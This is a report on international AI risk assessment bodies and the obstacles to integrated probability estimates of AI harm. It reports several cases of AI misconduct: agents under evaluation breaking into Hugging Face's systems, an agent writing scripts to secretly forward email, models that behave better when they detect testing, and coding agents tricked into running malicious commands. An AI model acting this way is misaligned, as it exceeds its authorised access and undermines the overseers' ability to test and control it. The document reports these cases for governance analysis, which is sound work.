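# International AI risk assessment bodies and integrated probability estimates

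## What a risk assessment body does and what an integrated estimate is

A risk assessment body is an organisation that gathers and judges the evidence on a risk for governments but does not make the rules. Climate change has had one since 1988, while those for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. The International AI Safety Report, a periodic survey by independent experts, originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Both mainly cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Many of the gravest worries concern frontier AI, the most capable of these systems at a given time.

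The evidence covers too much ground for one group of specialists, so assessment bodies divide it by subject. Some experts study what the systems can do, while others study how people may misuse them, how they affect economies, or how governments and companies control them. In this report, a panel means one such group within a body, although the United Nations uses the word for its whole body. Besides the separate findings, governments may want to know how likely advanced AI is to cause a particular serious harm by a particular year. An integrated estimate is the probability of a defined harm by a defined date, stated with its uncertainty, that takes account of capability, misuse, economics and governance together.

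### Assessment, testing, regulation and negotiation

Testing a model is narrower than assessing risk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that capability evaluations focus on what AI systems "can and cannot do". A typical example is GPQA Diamond, an exam in doctoral-level science. The best models answered 36% of its questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). An assessor needs other evidence to determine whether this improvement has left anyone worse off.

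Regulation imposes duties. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers of frontier models to define thresholds of catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and publish the results, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). In negotiation, governments try to agree on what to do. When the United Nations (2026) released its panel's first report on 1 July, it announced that governments would receive the findings a few days later at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue is a forum for talks rather than a treaty conference, but it still illustrates the division of labour, since the scientists finished their report before the governments met.

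Assessment bodies present their work as separate from policymaking. The UN panel calls itself "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. The separation is incomplete, because assessors have to choose which harms to study, and that choice affects what governments hear about. The 2026 report, the second edition, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition covered, because the UN panel would cover the broader ground.

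### Why a capability is not yet a risk

In safety engineering, the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. Capability scores measure neither probability nor severity, so the paper treats them as inputs to a calculation of risk. It criticizes most published attempts to estimate AI risk for producing only the inputs and not calculating the risk itself.

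The risk from an AI model depends partly on factors that tests of the model don't measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, if 200 criminal groups use an AI system, each makes five attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. A stronger model that doubles the success rate doubles the damage to $20 million. If a rule restricts the stronger model to vetted customers and only 20 of the groups get access, the damage from attacks made with it falls to $2 million, although its test scores stay the same. Defenders could reduce the damage further by using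 the model to repair their own weaknesses, and attackers could greatly increase it by targeting hospitals or power grids.

Developers know this but often use capability as a proxy for risk anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders earlier access to AI than attackers, says that real-world cyber risk depends on factors including the ease and cost of adopting a capability, the balance of resources between the two sides and the size of the possible harm. It then recommends using capability level as a proxy because a full analysis is difficult. The proxy may be adequate for a company that has to decide this month who gets access, but it is a poor guide for a government that wants to know how much harm to expect, because it leaves out access and defences.

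Some dangers involve no attacker, such as a system acting against its instructions. The likelihood of harm then depends on the system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists assessing propensities as a research task alongside assessing capabilities. It also states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Even the capability results used in a risk estimate are therefore uncertain, and a low score is weaker evidence that a system is safe than a high score is that it has the ability.

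There is a similar gap between the technology and economic harm. The United Nations report traces a chain from the technology to access, then to adoption by firms, then to spread across sectors and countries, and finally to economic outcomes. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing effects near zero on employment, hours or wages. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only one age group, but it is consistent with the panel's view that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

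### Three meanings of "integrated"

People call an assessment integrated when it covers every subject in one report. The UN panel's report is integrated in this sense because it covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and governance. This is very useful to readers, who can notice, for example, that a finding about access in one chapter bears on a finding about misuse in another. But readers have to make that connection themselves, and the report doesn't combine its findings into a probability.

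Some assessments go further and rank risks on a common scale. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) gives the likelihood and potential impact of a broad range of threats to the country. Separate departments own the risks in their fields and assess them with a shared method, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains for the 2023 edition. Each department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of its risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. Without this rule, according to guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the ranking might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. On the matrix in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period, and impact combines seven broad categories.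 A pandemic is in the top row for impact and an earthquake is in the bottom one. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies a similar method to health hazards, with a five-year window and scores from 1 to 5.

One strength of the British practice is that departments that know little about each other's work can use the same definition of likelihood. But each point on the matrix is the probability of a single scenario, so two points don't show whether a pandemic would make a successful attack on hospital computers more likely, or how likely both are to happen in the same winter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains.

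The third meaning is the most demanding, and the claim that separate panels prevent integrated estimates applies only to it. It requires estimating the probability of a defined harm from joint probabilities, which are the probabilities that several things happen together, such as a capability existing, someone misusing it, and the defences failing. A body can publish an excellent report in one volume, and even a sound ranking, without having such an estimate.

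### Turning a vague question into an answerable one

The question "How dangerous is AI?" can't be answered with a probability, because nobody could tell afterwards whether the answer had been right. Murray and colleagues criticize qualitative forecasts in general for this reason. A prediction that AI will "significantly" raise the damage from cyberattacks is hard to refute, whereas a prediction of a tenfold rise can be shown to be wrong. They aim for forecasts that give an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages. To turn the vague question into a forecast of this kind, someone has to specify at least four things.

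The definition first has to specify the harm and its severity. One existing threshold, from Senate Bill 53, is more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages. The definition also has to state when a harm counts as caused by AI. This is hard to apply in practice. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual public trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

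An estimate also depends on the period it covers. Two people who agree about a risk can give very different probabilities if one is estimating for the next year and the other for the next twenty.

The assumed policies matter because governments react. An estimate may hold today's laws constant, assume a particular new law, or include a forecast of what legislators will do. An assessment body that does not want to recommend policy can give a probability under each of several policies and leave the choice to others.

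The population of systems needs the most careful definition. It may include only the models of a few large companies, or also open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run where the developer cannot monitor them. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than models alone. If an estimate is for a date more than a year or two away, many of the relevant systems do not exist yet.

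With these choices made, the vague question might become:

> What is the probability that at least one event between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and would not have happened without the help of a general-purpose AI system, if the laws in force on 1 January 2027 stay unchanged? The question covers every general-purpose AI system that the public can use or download, and those in use inside the companies that develop them.

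The resulting wording is clumsy and still open to dispute, so an independent committee would have to decide how to interpret "would not have happened without". But if two experts answered 2% and 20%, they would now be disagreeing about how likely the same danger is, whereas before they might only have had different dangers in mind.

Even a perfect answer to the question above would leave out some harms. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that clear estimates can capture harms such as discrimination or violations of human rights, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. A government that worries about several harms therefore needs to ask more than one question.

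### Probabilities that depend on each other

A commuter kept a diary for 100 mornings. The train was late on 20 of them, so the marginal probability of a late train, meaning its probability regardless of what else happens, is 20%. It was late on 12 of the 30 rainy mornings and 8 of the 70 dry ones. The conditional probability of a late train is therefore 40% given rain and about 11% given no rain. Dependence is the degree to which one event changes the probability of another, and here it is considerable.

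Suppose the weather office had recorded only how often it rained, and the railway only how often trains were late. Both figures would be correct, but no one could calculate from them how often the commuter ends up both wet and late, because neither office had recorded how often trains were late on rainy mornings.

Panels on AI could be in the same position. One might estimate the probability that systems with some dangerous ability exist by 2030, and another might estimate the probability that strict rules on access are in force by then. The two events probably depend on each other, but it is debatable whether the dangerous ability would make strict rules more or less likely. It may alarm governments into acting, or rivalry over it may make them reluctant to restrain their own companies.

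Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days when she says "30%". This is a modest achievement, since a forecaster who gave the long-run average every day would also be well calibrated, but poorly calibrated probabilities mislead. Calibration is very hard to check for catastrophes. If 2031 ends without the event in the question above, the expert who said 2% and the expert who said 20% will both look reasonable. Evidence of calibration therefore has to come mostly from smaller, more frequent events, and it is uncertain how far skill at forecasting those carries over to catastrophes.

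Dividing an assessment body's work among subject panels would rule out a joint probability of a defined harm if no procedure could recover from the separate panels how their subjects depend on each other. If the panels can agree on definitions and answer conditional questions about one another's subjects, a joint probability is still possible but takes more effort and organisation. Working as a single group would not remove the difficulty of accounting for dependence. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call rarely justified, although no division into panels forced the modellers to make it.

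## The international bodies that assess AI risk today

Two international bodies publish broad assessments of AI risk: the United Nations' scientific panel and the expert group behind the *International AI Safety Report*. A network of government institutes has the narrower task of testing models, and a scientific panel advises the European Commission on applying the European Union's AI Act. The four bodies differ most in the evidence they can get. None is known to have published an integrated probability estimate.

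### The UN panel and its first report

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Some accounts mention a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. This was probably the Assembly's vote to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, since it cannot have been the vote on the resolution.

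The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Each year they must present the Global Dialogue with a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also issue thematic briefs on any issue they think needs one, form working groups, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Their mandate is to synthesize and analyse existing research, so they depend on what others have found and made available.

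The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their first report less than four months later, on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They call the report preliminary. The next annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* groups its findings into seven domains. The table shows where to find the components of an integrated estimate.

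| Domain | What it contributes to a risk estimate |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Capability |
| Societal applications (science, health, education, agriculture) | Benefits, and the conditions for safe use |
| Economic implications | Economics |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Misuse, loss of control |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Misuse for persuasion and surveillance |
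| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Harm to individuals, including misuse |
| Management, governance and reliability | Governance, and the testing of capability |

Only economics fits neatly into one domain. Misuse comes up in three, with cyberattacks in the fourth, election deepfakes in the fifth, and AI-generated images of child abuse in the sixth. Much of the discussion of testing, which supplies the evidence on capability, is under governance. Someone estimating the risk of a major cyberattack would need inputs from at least the first, fourth and seventh domains.

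The panel does some of this collecting itself. A passage on cybersecurity in the United Nations report brings together the dangerous abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and similar models, the limits on access to them and their use by defenders. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Developers gave these models only to selected organisations. With the models' help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel does not estimate whether these factors together will lead to more successful attacks or fewer.

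### No probability of harm, but some useful connections

The report contains no probability of a defined harm by a defined date. The few percentages that might look like one are rates observed under particular conditions. For example, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, and studies found harmful responses in 9% of chatbot interactions about mental health. The 84% figure measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is only one input to a calculation of risk.

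The panel describes the risk of catastrophe only in words, without numerical probabilities. It writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is important, but it would be true whether the probability of such harm was 0.1% or 50%.

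Several passages link one domain to another, usually giving the direction of an effect without its size. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up capability progress, which the panel says would make loss of control more likely. The panel also writes that security flaws and alignment failures, in which an AI system's behaviour diverges from human goals, "interact and compound". These are claims of probabilistic dependence, and an assessor could use them only after finding out how strong the dependence is, for example whether a security flaw doubles the chance that a misaligned system does serious damage or raises it by a tenth.

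In its economics chapter, the panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting. The survey covered total factor productivity in the United States, which is roughly the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The median forecast for its growth in 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. A joint estimate has to include many conditional forecasts like the second one.

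Most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts was about how much a given amount of AI progress would affect the economy, so better capability forecasts would settle little of it. The chapter is also inconsistent about the 1.2% figure. The main text presents it as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote presents it as total productivity growth, which would include everything else that makes an economy more efficient. Another group of experts would need to know which is correct before using the figure as an input.

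Near the end, the panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- the effects on jobs
- the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors
- the environment
- the global supply chain of AI
- how well governance instruments work
- the effects on individuals and societies

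The panel finds that AI is progressively reducing the expertise an attacker needs to carry out a biological attack. It considers the extent of this risk poorly understood, along with the conditions under which someone could deliberately cause a pandemic. It has inventoried existing governance instruments but found little evidence of their effects.

The list includes misuse, economics and governance, which are three of the four ingredients of an integrated estimate. It omits the fourth, capability, although the panel devotes a separate section to the difficulty of measuring it. People can still give a wide probability range for something they understand badly, but their poor understanding affects how useful the range is. If nobody knows how well access rules work, estimates of harm under strict and lax rules will be hard to tell apart.

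### A brief about a single event

The panel organised its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, around a single incident and what it implies about keeping control of AI agents. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test.

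In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio warns that people could lose control of an AI system if it has an unintended goal, can pursue it and operates where nothing prevents it from doing so. All three conditions were present in July. Studying a single event therefore brought together evidence on training, capability, security practice and governance that would otherwise have been in separate chapters, and it took about ten weeks.

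The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and the panel does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This position is reasonable because a single incident proves that the three conditions can occur together but gives little evidence of how often they will. To estimate that rate, an assessor would need to know how many times companies had run comparable agents and how many smaller escapes they had noticed, and only the companies have those records.

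By November the panel had apparently produced a paper on a second subject. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* mentions a thematic paper in which the panel stresses the value of testing models in local languages.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. The panel reads this as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. Its remit therefore covers a terrorist group that uses AI to make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that does the same. Some cases are harder to place, such as a military intelligence agency using an AI model to shut down a foreign hospital, because the attacker is military but the victims are civilians.

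Because of the exclusion, the panel could estimate only part of the total risk. If it put the probability of a civilian AI disaster at 3%, the probability of a civilian or military AI disaster would be at least 3%, but the panel could not say how much higher. A government that wanted the total would have to get the military part from another source.

Military competition can also affect civilian risk, because governments that fear falling behind a rival may finance faster development or hesitate to restrict their own companies. An estimate of civilian harm alone therefore still needs assumptions about that competition, but the panel may not study the military uses that drive it.

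The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. States discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, in talks recently extended to 2028. In September 2026 the UN Security Council met to consider the existential risks of AI. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the only speaker from outside industry and the member countries was Bengio. The Council, which is responsible for peace and security, thus took scientific advice from the co-chair of a body that is not allowed to assess military AI. The panel's mandate probably excludes military AI partly to secure consensus, since the states with the most advanced military AI would have been reluctant to submit it to a UN assessment.

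### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, where he has more authority. Over 100 experts contribute to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio has final responsibility for the content. This allows the writers to be blunter than a committee might be, although readers have to put more trust in the judgement of one person and the team he has chosen.

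The 2026 edition has three parts, on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control, and systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Misuse is therefore much easier to find than in the UN report. Economics gets less space than in the UN report, and most of that is about jobs.

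The report gives no combined probability of harm, either overall or in any of its risk chapters. It describes the evidence for each risk and records where experts disagree. For example, it reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and an acceleration of AI capabilities by 2030 as all plausible. An assessor could estimate harm separately for each of these scenarios, but the report does not.

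At a session on the report in February 2026, Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes him as saying that researchers "should not make a claim that could be false", especially if governments might act on their work. This is a good rule for findings of fact, but it is harder to apply to probabilities, because an expert who gives an event a 5% chance has not made a false claim if the event then happens. Someone who followed the rule strictly might give no estimate rather than an honest but very uncertain one.

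The field moves too quickly for a yearly report, so the writers published two shorter updates between the first edition, in January 2025, and the second. The October 2025 update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. Asked in February what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rise of agents that work for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with each other. The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months later. In hindsight his warning was good, but nobody can measure how good it was because he gave no probability or date.

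Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Bengio is involved in both, and they share sources. The UN panel also repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including on how little outsiders know about developers' safety tests, so a finding that both report may rest on one set of studies.

### The testing institutes and the European panel

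Government institutes that test AI have cooperated in a network since November 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UN panel still calls it the AI Safety Institutes Network. The founding members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. The members compare methods and have tested models together, but they do not publish a joint assessment of AI risk.

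Some of these institutes have unpublished evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes one that tests frontier models before and after their release. Its work includes red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find out what a system can be made to do. An institute usually gets access to models by agreement with the developer. It may therefore know that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability months before anyone at the UN does, but the developer can limit what the institute examines or publishes.

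Of the four bodies, only the European panel has a way to obtain information that a company would prefer to keep private. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and in 2025 the European Commission advertised for 60 members. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, they can send the Office a formal alert. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, which can be fined for not complying. The Commission may evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

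These powers are for enforcement, and the experts have no duty to write a general account of AI risk. Confidentiality rules also protect much of what they learn. The Act mainly covers models offered on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally.

| Body | Published papers | Developers' disclosures | Unreleased models | Information by legal order |
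|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Main source | What is public | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Main source | What is public | No | No |
| Testing institutes | Yes | Also some confidential material | Sometimes, by agreement | Generally no |
| European panel | Yes | Also what the AI Office shares | Doubtful | Yes, through the Commission |

The bodies in the top half of the table, which write for every government, have the least access. They know less than the bodies in the bottom half, which have fewer obligations to the public.

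### How missing evidence distorts an estimate

Even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations report. This limited access can change a probability estimate. Suppose, for example, that outside researchers think there is a 30% chance that some company has an unreleased model that would greatly help attackers. They put the probability of a serious attack within a year at 10% if the model exists and 1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 30% of 10% plus 70% of 1%, or 3.7%. Testers who had examined the companies' models would know whether it exists, so their estimate would be either 10% or 1%.

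The outsiders' estimate of 3.7% is right given their evidence. But a government deciding how many people to assign to hospital cybersecurity would plan quite differently for 10% than for 1%. Combining the work of more outside experts would not help, because they would all lack the same fact.

Selective publication can also make models look safer than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault, and that companies publish test results for half of the faulty models and 80% of the sound ones. The published results cover 10 faulty models and 64 sound ones, so an assessor who relied on them would put the share of faulty models at about 14% instead of 20%. Among the 26 models without published results, 10 are faulty, or about 38%. An assessor who knew the companies' publishing habits could correct for them, but outsiders have to guess those habits too.

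Delays in disclosure also limit what assessment bodies can include in their reports. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Near misses like this help in estimating rates because they are more common than disasters, but a report finished in early November would have missed this one.

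Other evidence goes unreported. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A count of AI incidents will therefore miss many in poor countries. According to the United Nations report, models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so tests in English probably understate the danger in those languages.

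Depth of access also matters, because an evaluator who can only question a model learns less than one who can examine its internal computations. This difference has become important because some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Researchers have trained tools that use a model's internal activity to assess whether it is being honest, but outside evaluators can use these on a closed model only if its developer gives them access to that activity.

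### Tiered disclosure

Full publication would solve some of these problems, but a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help criminals and competitors as well as assessors. Under tiered disclosure, how much detail each person receives about a system would depend on how sensitive the detail is and what they need it for.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a simulated hospital network without help. In the public tier, the developer would announce that the model had crossed a danger threshold and say who could use it. In the confidential tier, the assessment body would learn how many times the developer had run the test, how often the model succeeded and which other tests the model had taken. In the secure tier, a small team would work with the model itself and repeat the test.

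That team would then send the assessment body the answer to a question both had agreed on beforehand, such as "What is the probability that an attacker of average skill, using this model, could shut down a typical hospital within a month?" The answer might be "between 5% and 15%". The body could use this in a wider estimate without learning how the attack works. It would have to define the attacker, the hospital and the month as the testers did, or the number would be useless.

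If developers decide which information goes into which tier, they will be tempted to classify embarrassing results as dangerous, so an independent official would need the power to overrule them. Making secret material public by default after a set date would also help, particularly since old vulnerabilities are much less dangerous once fixed.

A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot check a number whose basis is secret. A second team with the same access could repeat the work, and the assessment body could publish the questions in advance and score any answers that could later be checked. Neither step would convince a government that distrusted both teams. This would be especially difficult for the UN panel, whose members include citizens of the United States, China and Russia. A developer or its government might refuse to show all of them the details of a model's offensive abilities.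 The panel could still receive probabilities from testing institutes, if its members accepted work that most of them could not inspect.

Disclosure rules can also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't look for a dangerous ability has nothing to report. The rules would therefore need to require a minimum set of tests. The UN panel compares the present situation unfavourably with that of medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardized independent assessment. The press release for its September brief cites aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned from incident reporting.

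Governments took up parts of this idea at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a common framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and reporting of serious incidents across borders. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology. Both would make it easier to combine estimates, even if no body gained new powers. Norway and Finland had already won support from 32 states and the European Commission for a call to control frontier models. The call includes risk assessments before release and an international agency.

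The summit did not change the UN panel's mandate. It ended with a political appeal by the hosts, and the proposed framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. An incident reporting system would be of little use without the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed itself.

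## Who chooses the experts and who approves the findings

An assessment body with full access to the evidence still needs people to interpret it and a rule for approving their findings. Governments want some influence over both, and are more likely to act on findings they helped shape. But their influence can weaken the findings, especially statements about probability.

Several designs for an AI assessment body predate the UN panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body in which experts would work out a common scientific position. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two bodies, one to run a slow UN process that closely involves governments and one to produce a faster annual report by independent scientists.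 *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) is the most detailed plan, with a council of states, a committee of experts and four working groups. After the General Assembly created the panel, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University in The Global Observatory, described four ways to divide the work of collecting and analysing data.

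### Nomination and appointment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its open call for members in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 to the General Assembly, which appointed them. Governments could nominate people, but no government had a right to a seat, and no more than two members could share a nationality.

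This procedure limited governments' role but did not satisfy all of them. Inquirer Plus quotes an American representative who complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

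Governments have a larger role at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science, because they nominate most of the experts from whom its scientific leaders choose authors. Ho and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, which has no equally robust discipline to protect experts from political interests. If a government nominates a sympathetic climate scientist, other scientists can still check that person's claims against a long record of measurements. An expert estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has much less evidence, so the estimate depends more on who the expert is.

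Morse and colleagues propose that governments approve the experts but not select them. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three years, and the council would approve a list of 15 to 20 experts prepared by the Secretary-General's office. That expert committee would appoint 15 to 20 specialists to each working group, so the states would have no direct say in choosing the 60 to 80 people who do most of the detailed work. The aviation and nuclear agencies of the UN system have similar councils of states.

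### Conflicts of interest

An assessment body can exclude people who have a conflict of interest or require them to disclose it. The UN chose disclosure. An early draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but the draft of 17 July (United Nations, 2025) required them to. Members now have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

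Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the lack of itemized public information about each member's interests, though it does not claim that companies have captured the panel. The criticism is fair, because readers can't use disclosures made only inside the UN to decide how much to trust a finding. The principles for the *International AI Safety Report*, given in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, call for transparency about contributors' interests.

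Morse and colleagues propose that no one on the expert committee should work for a company or government or earn significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could join. Each working group could still include up to three people with industry ties, because companies know things about their models that outsiders do not. The United Nations University (2025) also recommends using private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

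The ban on government employees would keep all staff of the state institutes that test AI models off the committee, including some of the few outsiders who have examined unreleased systems. Morse and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making the British institute vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks.

Conflicts of interest are hard to correct for in a probability estimate because they could bias it in either direction. An employee of an AI company may understate the danger of its products to avoid regulation, or overstate their power because a powerful product attracts investors. A government scientist might play down a risk from a national champion and exaggerate one from a rival country.

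### Drafting the report

The members of the UN panel wrote its report. According to the report, three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the panel on matters of substance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also allows the panel to consult outside experts informally.

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out that the resolution doesn't say how to set the rules of procedure. At the climate and biodiversity bodies, a plenary of all member states sets them. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules. Guterres told members at the panel's first meeting that they would have to establish their working methods and deliver an assessment "in the span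 of a few months" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

Morse and colleagues would fix more of this in advance. Their four working groups would cover:

- AI capabilities and risks, including malicious use and loss of control
- the impacts of AI on economies and societies
- access to AI, including training for workers and governments
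- AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals

This division would help with part of an integrated estimate, because the same group would study capability and misuse. But another group would study the labour market, and no group would be dedicated to governance. The expert committee would draft the annual report from all four groups' work, and Morse and colleagues suggest giving this task to generalists. This is useful because specialists have little reason to notice that two groups have defined the same term differently. To produce a joint probability, however, the generalists would also need the power to send questions back to the groups, such as how likely a dangerous ability is to spread under a particular access rule.

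Ho and colleagues suggest that the Commission on Frontier AI could prepare for this earlier by starting with a "Conceptual Framework", as the biodiversity body did, to give researchers a common language. Agreeing on definitions before anyone makes estimates is probably easier than reconciling them afterwards, when a new definition might force a group to withdraw its results.

The Global Observatory's article lists options that differ in who assesses the risks. The UN could collect and analyse data on global risks. It could assess countries one by one, as international monitors do for food insecurity, or ask governments to assess themselves and report the results, as governments do for epidemics. It could also publish data and leave the analysis to each country. According to the article, the panel will probably begin with global risks. The article suggests adding national assessments later,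 partly to find out whether policies work.

Self-assessment would cost the UN little and would draw on local knowledge, but the reports would vary in quality. Each government would also write the first version of the findings about itself, so it could leave out an embarrassing incident before any international expert saw the evidence. Independent drafters at the UN could not then restore it.

### Who may change the text

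The designs differ most in whether outsiders must approve the findings. The UN panel has full discretion over its report, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Oweke reports that developing countries had wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Countries of the global North opposed any channel for government influence.

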